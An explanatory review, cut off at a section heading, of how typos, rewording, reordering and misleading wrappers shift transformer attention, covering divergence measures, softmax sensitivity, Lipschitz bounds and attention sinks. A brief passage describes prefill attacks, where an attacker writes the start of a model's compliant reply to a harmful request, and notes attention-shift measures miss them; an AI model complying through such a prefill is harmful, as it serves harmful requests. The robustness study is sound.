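# Attention shifts under input perturbation: whether they signal instability in transformers, and whether penalising them improves robustness

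## What is an attention pattern, and how is a shift in it measured?

Large language models such as GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, neural networks that predict text one piece at a time. A transformer repeatedly passes information between the words of a prompt, and a mechanism called attention sets how much each word contributes. Small changes in wording alter those contributions, sometimes by a lot. Researchers have begun to ask whether these shifts are a sign that the model is unstable, and whether training it to avoid them would make it more reliable.

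*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example prompt "Which option best explains why the ice melted faster on the metal surface?" and changes one letter, so that "explains" becomes "expkains". A person still understands the question easily, but the model receives a different sequence of text fragments and spreads its attention over them differently. That change in attention could be a warning that the answer is about to be wrong, or it could show only that the prompt has a typo in it. Deciding between these depends on what "changed attention" means, and the studies in this area use several definitions that can disagree.

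### From a prompt to an attention pattern

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector using information from the others. Within a layer, several attention heads combine this information in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a prompt produces 144 attention patterns, one per head.

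Each head makes three new vectors from every token's vector: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching. The head multiplies one token's query with another token's key, and a large product means a close match. The value holds the content that the head will pass on. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, one row per token, the computation is:

S = QKᵀ / √d

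A = softmax(S), row by row

O = AV

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector, and dividing by √d keeps the products from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The entries of S are the attention scores. Softmax exponentiates each score in a row and divides the result by the row's total, so that A_ij = exp(S_ij) / Σ_k exp(S_ik). Row i of A therefore holds the attention weights of token i, which are non-negative and sum to one. In models that generate text, a causal mask sets the weights of all later positions to zero, so each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The head's output O contains, for each token, the average of the value vectors weighted by that token's attention weights.

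Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, stress that the scores S, the weights A and the output O are different objects. For example, scores of about 1.95, 0.69 and 0 give the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding 5 to all three scores changes S a great deal but leaves A the same. A typo alters the values as well as the queries and keys, so O can change even where A does not. Studies measure or intervene on different objects among these three, so a finding about one does not automatically apply to the others. Zhu and colleagues report weights but transplant scores in one of their experiments, while Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, swap the outputs of whole heads.

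### Which edits keep the meaning

If an edit changes what the prompt asks, the model should attend and answer differently, and those changes are not instability. The kind of edit therefore needs to be established before any shift is measured. The table applies the common kinds of edit to the ice question.

| Perturbation | Example | Same meaning? | Same number of tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typo | "expkains" for "explains" | Usually | Often not |
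| Swapped letters | "meltde" for "melted" | Usually | Often not |
| Filler | "Um, which option…" | Yes | No |
| Synonym | "quicker" for "faster" | Mostly | Not always |
| Paraphrase | "Pick the best reason why ice on metal melted sooner" | If the paraphrase is good | Rarely |
| Reordering | "the metal faster surface on" | Depends on what moves | Yes, if only tokens trade places |
| Random substitution | "harbour" for "explains" | No | Yes, if token replaces token |
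| Misleading wrapper | "I'm fairly sure it's B", then the question | The question stays, the context changes | No |

Most of the difficulty comes from perturbations that may or may not preserve meaning. Zhu and colleagues class typos as meaning-preserving, which is fair for "expkains" but not for numbers, because swapping the digits of 48 gives another valid number, 84, and so a different arithmetic problem. Li and colleagues combine typos with the deletion of some words in one test condition, and deleting a word can remove meaning. Chan and colleagues draw synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and these may fit the wrong sense of a word. They also reorder text by shuffling the tokens within a stretch of it, which keeps the vocabulary but breaks the syntax. Swapping two independent sentences would also count as reordering, but it would disrupt the text much less.

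A wrapper is a separate kind of perturbation that leaves the question intact and surrounds it with text that pushes towards a bad answer. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses wrappers such as a user's hint that a wrong option is right. The added text has meaning, but it doesn't change the correct answer.

### How far has a row moved?

For example, one row of a head's attention pattern might show the token being processed attending to three tokens with weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean prompt and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) on the perturbed prompt. Three tenths of the attention has moved from the first token to the third.

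The most direct measure is the Frobenius distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between matching entries. For this row it is √(0.3² + 0² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, against a maximum of about 1.41 for any single row. The distance over a whole matrix grows with the number of rows, so long prompts score higher than short ones unless the researcher corrects for length. A rise from 0.01 to 0.11 also counts the same as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, although the first is an elevenfold increase.

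Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) works with ratios instead:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_j p_j ln(p_j / q_j)

With the clean row as p and the perturbed row as q, the KL divergence is 0.253 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the rows gives 0.331 nats, so the value depends on the direction of comparison. Worse, KL is infinite if q is zero at any position where p is not, which can happen when a causal mask blocks a position in one row but not the matching position in the other.

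Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) repairs both faults by comparing each row with their average, m = ½(p + q):

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

In the example, m is (0.55, 0.2, 0.25). The clean row lies 0.077 nats from m and the perturbed row 0.061, so the JSD is about 0.069. JSD ranges from 0, for identical rows, to ln 2 (about 0.693), for rows that put no weight on the same token. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses JSD rather than KL because it is symmetric, has a fixed range and is numerically stable when two distributions barely overlap. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses the same 0-to-0.693 scale. Both papers, however, apply JSD to the model's next-token predictions rather than to attention rows, so interpreting a JSD value requires knowing which distributions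 it compares.

The row has redirected 30% of its weight, and its JSD is 0.069, a tenth of the maximum. JSD does not rise in proportion to the weight moved. If only 15% had moved, the JSD would have been 0.021, less than a third as large, so small shifts produce values close to zero.

Gautam and colleagues compute the JSD for each row of each head, then average over tokens, heads and layers. They chose JSD after comparing seven candidate losses over 5,000 training steps. The JSD-based losses stayed near 0.01, those based on squared differences reached the hundreds, and a loss on the attention outputs O was the least stable. These results are good reasons to use JSD as a smooth training signal, but they are not evidence that it tracks wrong answers better than the alternatives do. Averaging can also hide a shift in an important head. If one of GPT-2's 144 heads shifts by 0.069 and the others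 do not move, the average is 0.0005.

Chan and colleagues instead measure whether attention has become more spread out or more concentrated. They use the entropy of a row, −Σ_j p_j ln p_j, which is highest when all weights are equal. They divide it by its maximum for the number of tokens available, average over positions (leaving out the first, which can attend only to itself), and subtract the clean value from the perturbed one. The example row's normalised entropy rises from 0.73 to 0.96, so its attention has clearly spread out. But entropy does not show which token gained weight. If the row had changed to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), a different token would have had the most weight and the JSD would have been 0.253, but the entropy would have stayed the same.

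### The diversion ratio and its baseline

For typos, Zhu and colleagues use the diversion ratio, the fraction of attention that goes to corrupted tokens. If the third token in the example is misspelt, the ratio is 0.4. This measure is easy to understand and doesn't require matching one matrix to another.

An attention weight of 0.4 on the misspelt token is only slightly more than the 0.33 it would get if attention were spread evenly over the three tokens, but it is four times the 0.1 that the same position received on the clean prompt. The ratio also rises simply because more of the prompt is corrupted, and when every token is corrupted it equals one whatever the model does. The ratio should therefore be reported with the share of tokens that are corrupted. Zhu and colleagues compare the two and find that the ratio often exceeds the share.

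In one of their worked cases, typos lengthened a maths problem from 48 tokens to 63, and the corrupted fragments took 67% of the attention in the layers shown. Fifteen extra tokens mean that at least 16 of the 63 were fragments, so an even spread would have given them a quarter or more of the attention. The 67% is still striking, but less so with that comparison. The clean run is a second useful baseline. In a check on another experiment, the corrupted fragments held 0.121 of the attention, compared with a clean-run level of 0.079, so about two thirds of the apparent diversion was present before any typos were introduced.

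The ratio does not measure shifts in attention among the intact tokens, so a typo that moved attention from one correctly spelt word to another would leave it unchanged.

### When the two prompts do not line up

Frobenius distance, KL and JSD all compare attention rows entry by entry, so both rows must have the same length and their entries must refer to the same things. Typos often break this condition by changing the number of tokens, which changes the size of the attention matrix. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), "development" is a single token, but the misspelling "develoment" is split into three ("de", "vel" and "oment") and "develfopment" into four.

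Cutting both prompts to the same length makes the subtraction possible. Chan and colleagues truncate to 128 tokens when they compare the model's internal vectors, but they caution that this does not make the positions correspond. If an early typo adds two tokens, the word at position 40 in the original prompt sits at position 42 in the perturbed one. For experiments that depend on exact positions, they keep only random token substitution and shuffling, which don't change the token count. Shuffling still requires a choice between comparing the same position in both prompts and following the original token to its new position.

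A better remedy is to map the tokens of one prompt to those of the other. Zhu and colleagues do this with difflib, a standard Python tool for finding matching stretches in two sequences. When a word has split into fragments, they match each fragment to the word's clean token. Over their evaluation set, 99.3% of positions received a genuine counterpart. When clean scores are carried into the corrupted prompt, copying a word's score to all K of its fragments would count the word K times in the softmax. They therefore subtract ln K from each copy, so that the K exponentials add up to the original one. Without this correction, the fragments' attention rose to 0.145 instead of falling towards the clean level of 0.079. The correction brought it down to 0.089.

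A split word also has several rows, one per fragment, so researchers have to choose which to compare with the single clean row. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of how models reassemble split words, takes its measurements at the last fragment. This is sensible under a causal mask because earlier fragments don't have access to the whole word.

Even with a perfect map, a word can gain attention simply because it has been split into more tokens. If all scores are equal, a word that is one of four tokens receives a quarter of the attention, but if it is split in two, it receives two fifths. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) considers this objection for odd capitalisation, which also splits words (in Llama 3, "UNBELIEVABLY" takes six tokens and its lowercase form two), and rejects it partly because the shifts kept their direction across different families of tokenizer. *Investigating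 Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) uses a more direct check that keeps the number of tokens the same, comparing "you / neg", a misspelling of "young", with "y / oung", the correct word artificially split in two. Any difference between the two is much easier to attribute to the typo.

Paraphrases defeat token maps, because there may be hardly any shared tokens to map. Li and colleagues move up to segments of text, which they obtain by splitting at punctuation. For an output segment g_u and a source segment s_v they define

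C_uv = (1/|g_u|) Σ_{i in g_u} Σ_{j in s_v} A_ij

This sums the attention over all tokens in the source segment and averages it over the tokens in the output segment. Each row of C is again a set of shares, and the JSD between its clean and perturbed versions measures how far the model has redistributed attention among the segments. Splitting a word no longer breaks the comparison, since its pieces fall into the same segment and their weights add up, although the extra-keys effect can still inflate the sum. However, the measure loses detail. If the second and third tokens of the earlier example are merged, the row goes from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.6), and the JSD is 0.046 instead of the token-level 0.069. The measure misses any movement within a segment, which could include a shift from a key number to the word beside it. The segments must also correspond between the two inputs, which is not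 guaranteed when a paraphrase fuses two sentences. Li and colleagues offer the statistic as a diagnostic proxy and disclaim any full causal reading of it.

Wrappers leave the wording of the original question unchanged, so alignment is simpler. Gautam and colleagues use character-level offset mapping, which records the span of characters each token covers and pairs tokens that cover the same characters of the question, even if the wrapper has changed their positions. The wrapper's own tokens have no partner. Dropping them leaves perturbed attention rows that sum to less than one, and rescaling those rows to sum to one hides how much attention went to the wrapper.

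The position of the added text can matter more than any of this. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as an enthusiastic agreement to a harmful request, and the model continues from there. Those words come after the prompt, so under a causal mask no prompt token can attend to them. Gautam and colleagues point out that the attention matrices over the prompt are then bit-for-bit identical with and without the prefill. Every measure in this section would therefore give a shift of exactly zero at those positions, even though the model may well go on to comply.

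## When does a shift in attention change the output?

In a prefill attack, the model's output can change while attention over the prompt stays the same. Attention can also shift a lot without changing an attention head's output. Both effects follow from the arithmetic inside a head.

### From an edited token to new scores

The model starts by looking up an embedding, a stored vector, for each token. A typo replaces some of these vectors, so a position that held h now holds h + ε. The head multiplies every vector by the same learned matrices, and therefore, as Li and colleagues write out, the query changes by ε times the query matrix. The key and the value change in the same way. Multiplying the new queries by the new keys gives the change in the scores:

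ΔS = (ΔQ Kᵀ + Q ΔKᵀ + ΔQ ΔKᵀ) / √d

A changed query alters every attention score in its token's row, while a changed key alters one score in the row of each token that can attend to it. In the first layer, an intact word therefore has new scores only at the corrupted tokens, unless the typo splits into extra tokens and shifts the word's position. By the second layer, the word's representation includes some of the typo's content, so its query, key and value change too. Words before the typo keep the same representations in every layer because the causal mask stops them from attending to it.

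### Which rows respond to a change in scores

Take a single row of the attention pattern and call its weights a₁, a₂ and so on. For small score changes ds, the softmax changes each weight by

da_i = a_i (ds_i − Σ_j a_j ds_j)

The sum is the average score change, weighted by the attention each token receives. A token's attention weight rises only if its score change exceeds this average, so adding 5 to every score has no effect. Because the difference is multiplied by a_i, a token with almost no attention gains very little at first.

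If only one score changes, the formula reduces to da_i = a_i (1 − a_i) ds_i. The multiplier a_i (1 − a_i) peaks at ¼, when the token receives half the attention. For a token that receives 99%, it is about 0.01. Modest changes in the scores of such a saturated row hardly change its attention weights.

A row spread evenly over 100 tokens also has a multiplier of about 0.01 for each token, but it is not saturated. If half of its scores rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, about 5% of the attention moves. In the 99% row, moving the dominant score by 0.1 in either direction and all the others by 0.1 in the opposite direction shifts only about 0.2%. A row is most sensitive when the tokens with rising scores and those with falling scores each hold about half the weight.

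The largest score change also limits how much attention can move. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) contains a short proof that the absolute changes in a row's weights add up to no more than the largest change in any score. That total counts moved attention twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the share that moves is at most half the largest score change. In the three-token row from the previous section, the weights went from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Scores of (1.95, 0.69, 0) changing to (1.39, 0.69, 1.39) would produce this shift. After subtracting the constant that makes the largest score change as small as possible, that change is 0.97, so at most 49% of the attention could have moved, and 30% did. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) establishes the same factor of one half for a family of distance measures, and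 its estimates on attention scores from GPT-2 and Qwen3 are all below one half.

A tighter limit applies when the edit changes few scores. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) weights each score change by the attention its token receives as the scores move from their old values to their new ones. If all scores lie between −B and B, no token in a row of n can hold more than e^(2B)/n of the attention. With B = 1 and 1,000 tokens, that is 0.7%, so changing one token's score by 1 moves at most 0.7% of the attention. With B = 5, the formula gives 22, which is uninformative because a weight can't exceed 1. In a long prompt, a single typo therefore shifts little attention in heads that spread their attention widely, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for sharply focused heads.

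### Splitting the change in the output

The head's output changes from O = AV to O′ = A′V′. Subtracting and adding A′V splits the difference in two:

O′ − O = (A′ − A)V + A′(V′ − V)

The attention part, (A′ − A)V, is the effect of changing the attention weights while keeping the old values. The value part, A′(V′ − V), is the effect of changing the values under the new weights. The two parts sum exactly to the change in attention output, A′V′ − AV, for edits of any size, as long as the two prompts' tokens can be matched one to one.

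Suppose the three tokens in the example row have scalar values (1, 0, 1), which the edit doesn't change. The clean output is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and the perturbed output is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the output stays the same even though three tenths of the attention moved. With the values (1, 0, −1), the same shift changes the output from 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The JSD is 0.069 in both cases, because any measure computed from the weights alone is the same for both.

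Putting the softmax derivative into the attention part shows what makes the difference. For small changes,

dO = Σ_i a_i (ds_i − Σ_j a_j ds_j) v_i

which is the covariance between the score changes and the values, with each token weighted by its attention. The output moves only if the tokens that gain score carry different content from those that lose it. The formula is a guide for small edits only. On the example with values (1, 0, −1) it predicts a change of −0.38, whereas the true change is −0.6.

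The division of an output change between attention and values is not unique, because (A′ − A)V′ + A(V′ − V) is equally exact. Suppose the values start at (1, 0, 1) and the edit also changes the third value from 1 to −1, so that the output falls from 0.8 to 0. The original split attributes the whole fall to the values, while the alternative attributes −0.6 to attention and −0.2 to the values. The splits differ by the product (A′ − A)(V′ − V), which the original counts under values and the alternative counts under attention. This product vanishes for infinitesimal edits, the case that *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) analyses with a similar division into a value pathway and an attention-weight pathway. A typo is not infinitesimal, so anyone claiming that attention caused some percentage of an output change should state which split they used.

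### Large shifts that do little

The shift in the (1, 0, 1) example was harmless because the two tokens that traded attention had the same value. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) proves that long inputs always allow some harmless shifts, even when no two tokens are alike.

They count equations to show that many changes to a row of attention weights leave the head's output unchanged. For a row of 512 weights and value vectors with 64 entries, keeping the output fixed gives 64 equations, and requiring the new weights to sum to one adds another. That leaves at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions still gives valid weights, but the step may have to be tiny when nearly all the attention is on one token.

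Brunner and colleagues concluded that attention weights are non-identifiable, meaning that they can't be recovered from the head's output. They worked with BERT, which reads text in both directions, so each token has a weight for every token in the input. In a causal model, a token at position 40 has only 40 weights. If the 40 value vectors are linearly independent, any change to those weights changes the head's output at that position.

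Real perturbations may not follow these harmless directions. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the condition that the head's own queries and keys must be able to produce the alternative weights. If queries also have 64 entries, changing one token's query can push its row in at most 64 independent directions. A row of 512 weights that sum to one has 511 directions, which equals the 447 harmless ones plus these 64, so in general the two sets do not overlap. Changing a query therefore usually alters the output, at least slightly. Changed keys can push the row in other directions, but an edit that changes a token's key normally changes its value too.

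Brunner and colleagues proposed *effective attention*, which subtracts the component of the attention weights that does not affect the output. On Wikipedia text, effective and raw attention were identical for inputs shorter than 64 tokens and grew less correlated as inputs lengthened towards 128. Effective weights can be negative, so JSD, which is defined only for probability distributions, does not apply to them. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, "efficient" attention, whose weights still form a probability distribution.

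Attention shifts are also harmless when the tokens involved contribute very little to the head's output. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) rewrote that output as a sum with one term per token, the attention weight times the token's transformed value vector, and measured the length (norm) of each term. When they ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia sequences, the separator token, which marks the boundary between passages, received large weights but had short value vectors. The Spearman rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator token and −0.25 for commas and full stops.

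For all other tokens it was only −0.06. Low value norms are therefore a good reason to discount shifts among separators, but a much weaker reason to discount shifts among ordinary words. Across all tokens, including separators, the standard deviation of the norms in an average head was 22% of their mean. The norm is also only a rough guide, because the attention part depends on differences between values. Shifting attention between two tokens with identical value vectors doesn't change the output, even if those vectors are long.

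In generative models, the counterpart to the separator is the first token, usually a special marker for the beginning of the text. Many heads put most of their attention on it, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter one, gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values have much smaller norms than those of other tokens. Its key still gets high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. But because its value is so small, a head that attends to the sink adds almost nothing to the vector of the token being processed. Barbero and colleagues describe the pattern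 as an approximate "no-op" for when a head has nothing to contribute.

Moving attention between two sinks should have little effect on the output, but moving it from a sink to a content word can activate an idle head. Barbero and colleagues show such a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. It attends to the first token by default but switches sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, whose value vector has the largest norm in their example. A typo that added or removed an apostrophe would presumably switch this head on or off and change the output.

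Even a real change in the head's output may fade before it reaches the answer. The model adds the output to the token's existing vector, alongside the outputs of the other heads, and then processes the sum further. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) gives a first-order formula for the end of this process. If two prompts with the same meaning produce internal vectors h₀ and h₁, then

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

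where π(y | h) is the probability of the next token y and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest. A change in h at right angles to the gradient has no first-order effect on that token's probability, however large the attention shift behind it. The formula drops terms that grow with the square of the change, so it becomes unreliable for edits that move h a long way.

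### Small shifts that do a lot

When the attention weights stay fixed, any change in the output comes from the values. For example, with weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), changing the values from (1, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 1) lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.1.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much a transformer's output can change in response to a small edit of the input, then constructs a transformer that reaches this limit up to a constant factor. All attention scores in that transformer are equal, so every head spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens whatever the prompt contains. The edit therefore affects the output only through the values, and every measure of attention shift is zero even though the model is about as sensitive as the limit allows.

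When a sink takes most of the attention, a small shift in the rest can reverse the output. Suppose the first token is a sink with value 0, the other two tokens have values 1 and −1, and the attention row changes from (0.8, 0.2, 0) to (0.8, 0, 0.2). The JSD is 0.139, a fifth of its maximum, but the output goes from 0.2 to −0.2. Because the sink contributes nothing to the output, the remaining fifth of the attention determines all of it. Whether the reversal matters downstream depends on how large 0.2 is relative to the vector it is added to.

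The last step, choosing a token, can also magnify small differences. If a model gives two answer options nearly equal probabilities, a slight change in favour of the less likely one reverses its choice. If the gap is wide, reversing the choice takes a much larger change.

### How sensitive can attention be in theory?

Researchers often measure a function's sensitivity by its Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K such that changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

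Kim and colleagues' proof uses tokens that are single numbers. Suppose one token is 0 and the others are 10 and −10, with all learned matrices equal to 1. The zero token gives every token a score of 0, so it attends to all three equally and its output is their average, 0. If that token changes to 0.01, its scores for the other two become 0.1 and −0.1, its attention shifts slightly towards the 10, and its output rises to about 0.67, which is about 67 times the change in the input. Kim and colleagues show that this multiplier is essentially the variance of the tokens, so spreading them further apart raises it without limit. The attention shift is tiny, with about 3% of the weight moving and a JSD of around 0.0008, but the output changes much more because the values are far apart.

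Kim and colleagues also designed a variant that computes scores from the distance between query and key, and proved that it does have a Lipschitz constant. The models discussed here use the standard form, for which theorists have to assume that the inputs stay within some range. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), this assumption restricts little in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. It guarantees that a constant exists, but the constant may be too large to be useful. A review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), notes that the known bounds grow with the length of the input and the size of its vectors. Others therefore bound the sensitivity near one particular input. For example, *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a bound that depends on how the head distributes its attention at that input.

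*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) examines what happens as the vectors become very large. Each attention row then puts all its weight on a single token and stops responding to small edits, so the output changes only through the value vectors. The sensitivity is at most proportional to √n for n tokens, and it comes close to this limit when a fixed fraction of all tokens attend to the same one. Attention sinks show this pattern, which would be a concern if a typo could alter the sink. In a causal model, a typo later in the text cannot alter a fixed marker at the start, because the marker attends only to itself.

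The bounds in *On the Regularity of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2021) apply even when two inputs differ in length, so they cover typos that split words and edits that insert or delete words. The paper treats each input as a cloud of points, one per token, and measures how far the points must move on average to turn one cloud into the other. Replacing one token in a hundred therefore counts as a small change. However, these bounds divide by the smallest exponentiated score, and Vuckovic et al. concede that the bounds may be large in practice. If scores run from −5 to 5, the largest exponential is about 22,000 times the smallest.

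Kassner and Schütze found in 2019 that language models often filled the blank in "A beagle is a type of …" and "A beagle is not a type of …" with the same word, "dog". The answer is stable but wrong for the second sentence, which matters for any attempt to make models more stable. Vuckovic and colleagues suggest that attention may be too smooth. In their explanation, inserting "not" barely moves the cloud of tokens, so the internal vectors barely move either, and the final layer cannot separate the two sentences. They did not test this hypothesis, and their theorem can't establish it, because an upper limit with a large constant also allows the two sentences to end up far apart.

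### From one layer to many

The simplest way to bound a stack of layers is to multiply their constants, but the product grows very quickly. If each of 32 layers could enlarge a difference by half, the bound for the stack would be 1.5³², or about 430,000. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, use a product of this kind to bound the effect of padding tokens on the output probabilities. The guarantee is valid, but it assumes that every layer enlarges the difference as much as it can, in the same direction. *Exact Attention Sensitivity* also warns against deriving a universal rule about depth from the attention-weight term alone, because the attention-weight pathway in its bound grows with the square of the input size and with the norms of four learned matrices, while the value pathway involves only two of those matrices.

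Barbero and colleagues keep more of the structure. Their theorem follows every path by which a change in token i could reach token j, hopping between tokens or staying in place at each layer:

‖∂v_j(L) / ∂v_i(0)‖ ≤ C^L Σ_paths (ᾱ at layer L) × … × (ᾱ at layer 1)

Here v_i(0) is the vector of token i at the input, v_j(L) is the vector of token j after L layers, and C is the largest of the layers' constants. Each ᾱ sums the attention weights of all heads for one hop, plus a term for staying at the same token. A path contributes little if the attention along it is low.

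This suggests an explanation for sinks. Attention on the first token is not available for mixing the other tokens. Take a model with one head per layer. Without a sink, the combined weight of the paths into a token doubles at each layer, because attention and the residual connection each contribute 1. If 80% of the attention goes to the sink, the combined weight of paths from ordinary tokens grows by a factor of only 1.2. After ten layers, the totals are 1,024 without the sink and about 6 with it. Sinks would then limit the spread of perturbations, and larger models and models trained on longer texts should need stronger ones. The Llama 3.1 counts fit the prediction about size. The prediction about length fits results from Barbero and colleagues, who trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with training texts of 128 tokens and much stronger sinks with longer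 ones.

The theorem leaves out the attention part of the split above. To keep the result readable, its proof treats the queries and keys as independent of the values, so it never differentiates through the softmax. It bounds only how changed values spread through fixed attention weights, so it does not cover the three-number example from Kim and colleagues, where a slight shift in attention produces a large change.

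Barbero and colleagues also tested directly, in Gemma 7B, whether the sink limits how far a change spreads. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare, which keeps the number of tokens the same, and tracked the change through the internal vectors. It spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-text marker. However, they used a single pair of prompts, and removing the marker may do more than remove the sink. In one of their own small models, trained with the marker always in first place, removing it eliminated the sink but also raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the model had largely stopped predicting text properly. If Gemma suffers similar damage, that damage could explain the extra spread. The test also measured internal vectors, not answers, so it doesn't show whether the sink prevents any errors.

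## What do typos, rewording and reordering do to attention?

Mathematically, a large shift in attention can leave a model's answer unchanged and a tiny one can reverse it, so only measurements on trained models can show what usually happens. Researchers have measured the effects of typos and scrambled word order in some detail, but those of rewording much less. They disagree about whether typos scatter attention or concentrate it.

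### Which heads spread their attention

Chan and colleagues perturbed 300 Wikipedia passages from WikiText-2 in six ways. They replaced characters at random or with neighbours on the keyboard, replaced tokens or whole words at random, substituted synonyms, and shuffled the tokens within one stretch of text. At a perturbation rate of 30%, they measured the change in normalised entropy for each of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 and compared it with the head's normal behaviour.

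Some heads have recognisable functions. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads respond to repetition. Suppose the text reads "harbour seven green harbour" and the model is processing the second "harbour". A duplicate-token head attends to the first "harbour", while an induction head attends to "seven", the token after the first "harbour", which helps the model predict that "seven" will come next. A copying head, which is defined by its output, makes the model more likely to produce whichever token it attends to.

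Chan and colleagues scored every head on all four functions. They measured previous-token attention on the clean passages, and duplicate and induction attention on random sequences repeated twice. They calculated the copying score from each head's learned matrices alone. They then compared each score with the change in entropy using the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means high-scoring heads tended to spread their attention more than other heads did.

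| Perturbation | Induction heads | Previous-token heads | Duplicate-token heads | Copying heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 0.609 | −0.670 | 0.559 | 0.248 |
| Random tokens | 0.571 | −0.467 | 0.218 | 0.134 |
| Random words | 0.503 | −0.359 | 0.182 | 0.252 |
| Synonyms | 0.329 | −0.195 | 0.169 | 0.331 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.312 | −0.221 | −0.005 | 0.045 |
| Random characters | 0.271 | −0.217 | 0.016 | 0.097 |

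The induction score correlates positively under every perturbation, from 0.271 to 0.609, while the previous-token score correlates negatively, reaching −0.670 under shuffling. One plausible reason is that a previous-token head follows position, and scrambled text still has a token just before the current one. An induction head needs an earlier phrase that matches the current one, and shuffling breaks phrases up. This is only a guess, and Chan and colleagues use the correlations to describe how attention moves, without assigning any head type a causal role.

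They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the pooled numbers. The data contain 16 records per head, or 2,304 per perturbation, but don't identify which run each record came from, so the records can't be treated as independent repetitions. The correlations in the table have no uncertainty intervals. The relationships also vary a lot between layers, and head types are unevenly spread through the network, so some of the pooled correlation may reflect a head's depth rather than its function.

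Four of the perturbations (characters, typos, words and synonyms) can change the number of tokens. This matters less here than in Chan and colleagues' comparison of internal vectors, because entropy can be computed without matching token positions between the clean and perturbed inputs. However, the clean and perturbed averages still cover different sequences of tokens.

### Do typos scatter attention or concentrate it?

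A correlation across heads does not show whether entropy rose or fell overall. *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, an earlier blog post on the same model and dataset, examines this by fitting a straight line to each head's entropy as the perturbation gets stronger. Its author, emilyzfliu, is also the corresponding author of the Chan paper, so the post is not independent evidence. Shuffling raised entropy in many heads, random token substitution raised it in some and lowered it in others, and random characters mostly lowered it.

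emilyzfliu suggests that when most words have turned into unfamiliar fragments, some heads fall back on a few stable positions, much as they do with attention sinks. The drop is unlikely to be a side effect of length. The post's entropy is not divided by its maximum, so any extra tokens from broken words would tend to push it up.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* reaches the opposite conclusion about typos. The researchers tested ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan", with one random letter or digit inserted into the definition's most important token. The measure of concentration equals one minus the normalised entropy that Chan and colleagues use, so the two are directly comparable. In every model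 the largest drop in concentration was about ten times the largest rise, and the researchers conclude that heads deal with typos by attending widely to the context.

However, the scoring favours this result. For each head, the researchers took the concentration on the typo and subtracted the larger of two control values, one from the clean text and one from the correct word artificially split into as many tokens as the typo. If a head's concentration is 0.5 on the clean text and 0.4 on both the typo and the split word, it scores −0.1, even though splitting the word had the same effect as the typo. A head with 0.4 on the clean text and 0.5 on the other two scores 0. Heads whose attention spreads out when a word is split therefore count as responding to typos, while heads whose attention concentrates do not. This may explain much of the tenfold difference.

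I would treat the direction of the effect as open. One result comes from heavy noise in a small model from 2019, and the other from a single typo in newer models, measured with an asymmetric score. Entropy also cannot show whether attention has moved toward or away from the typo.

### How typos break words into fragments

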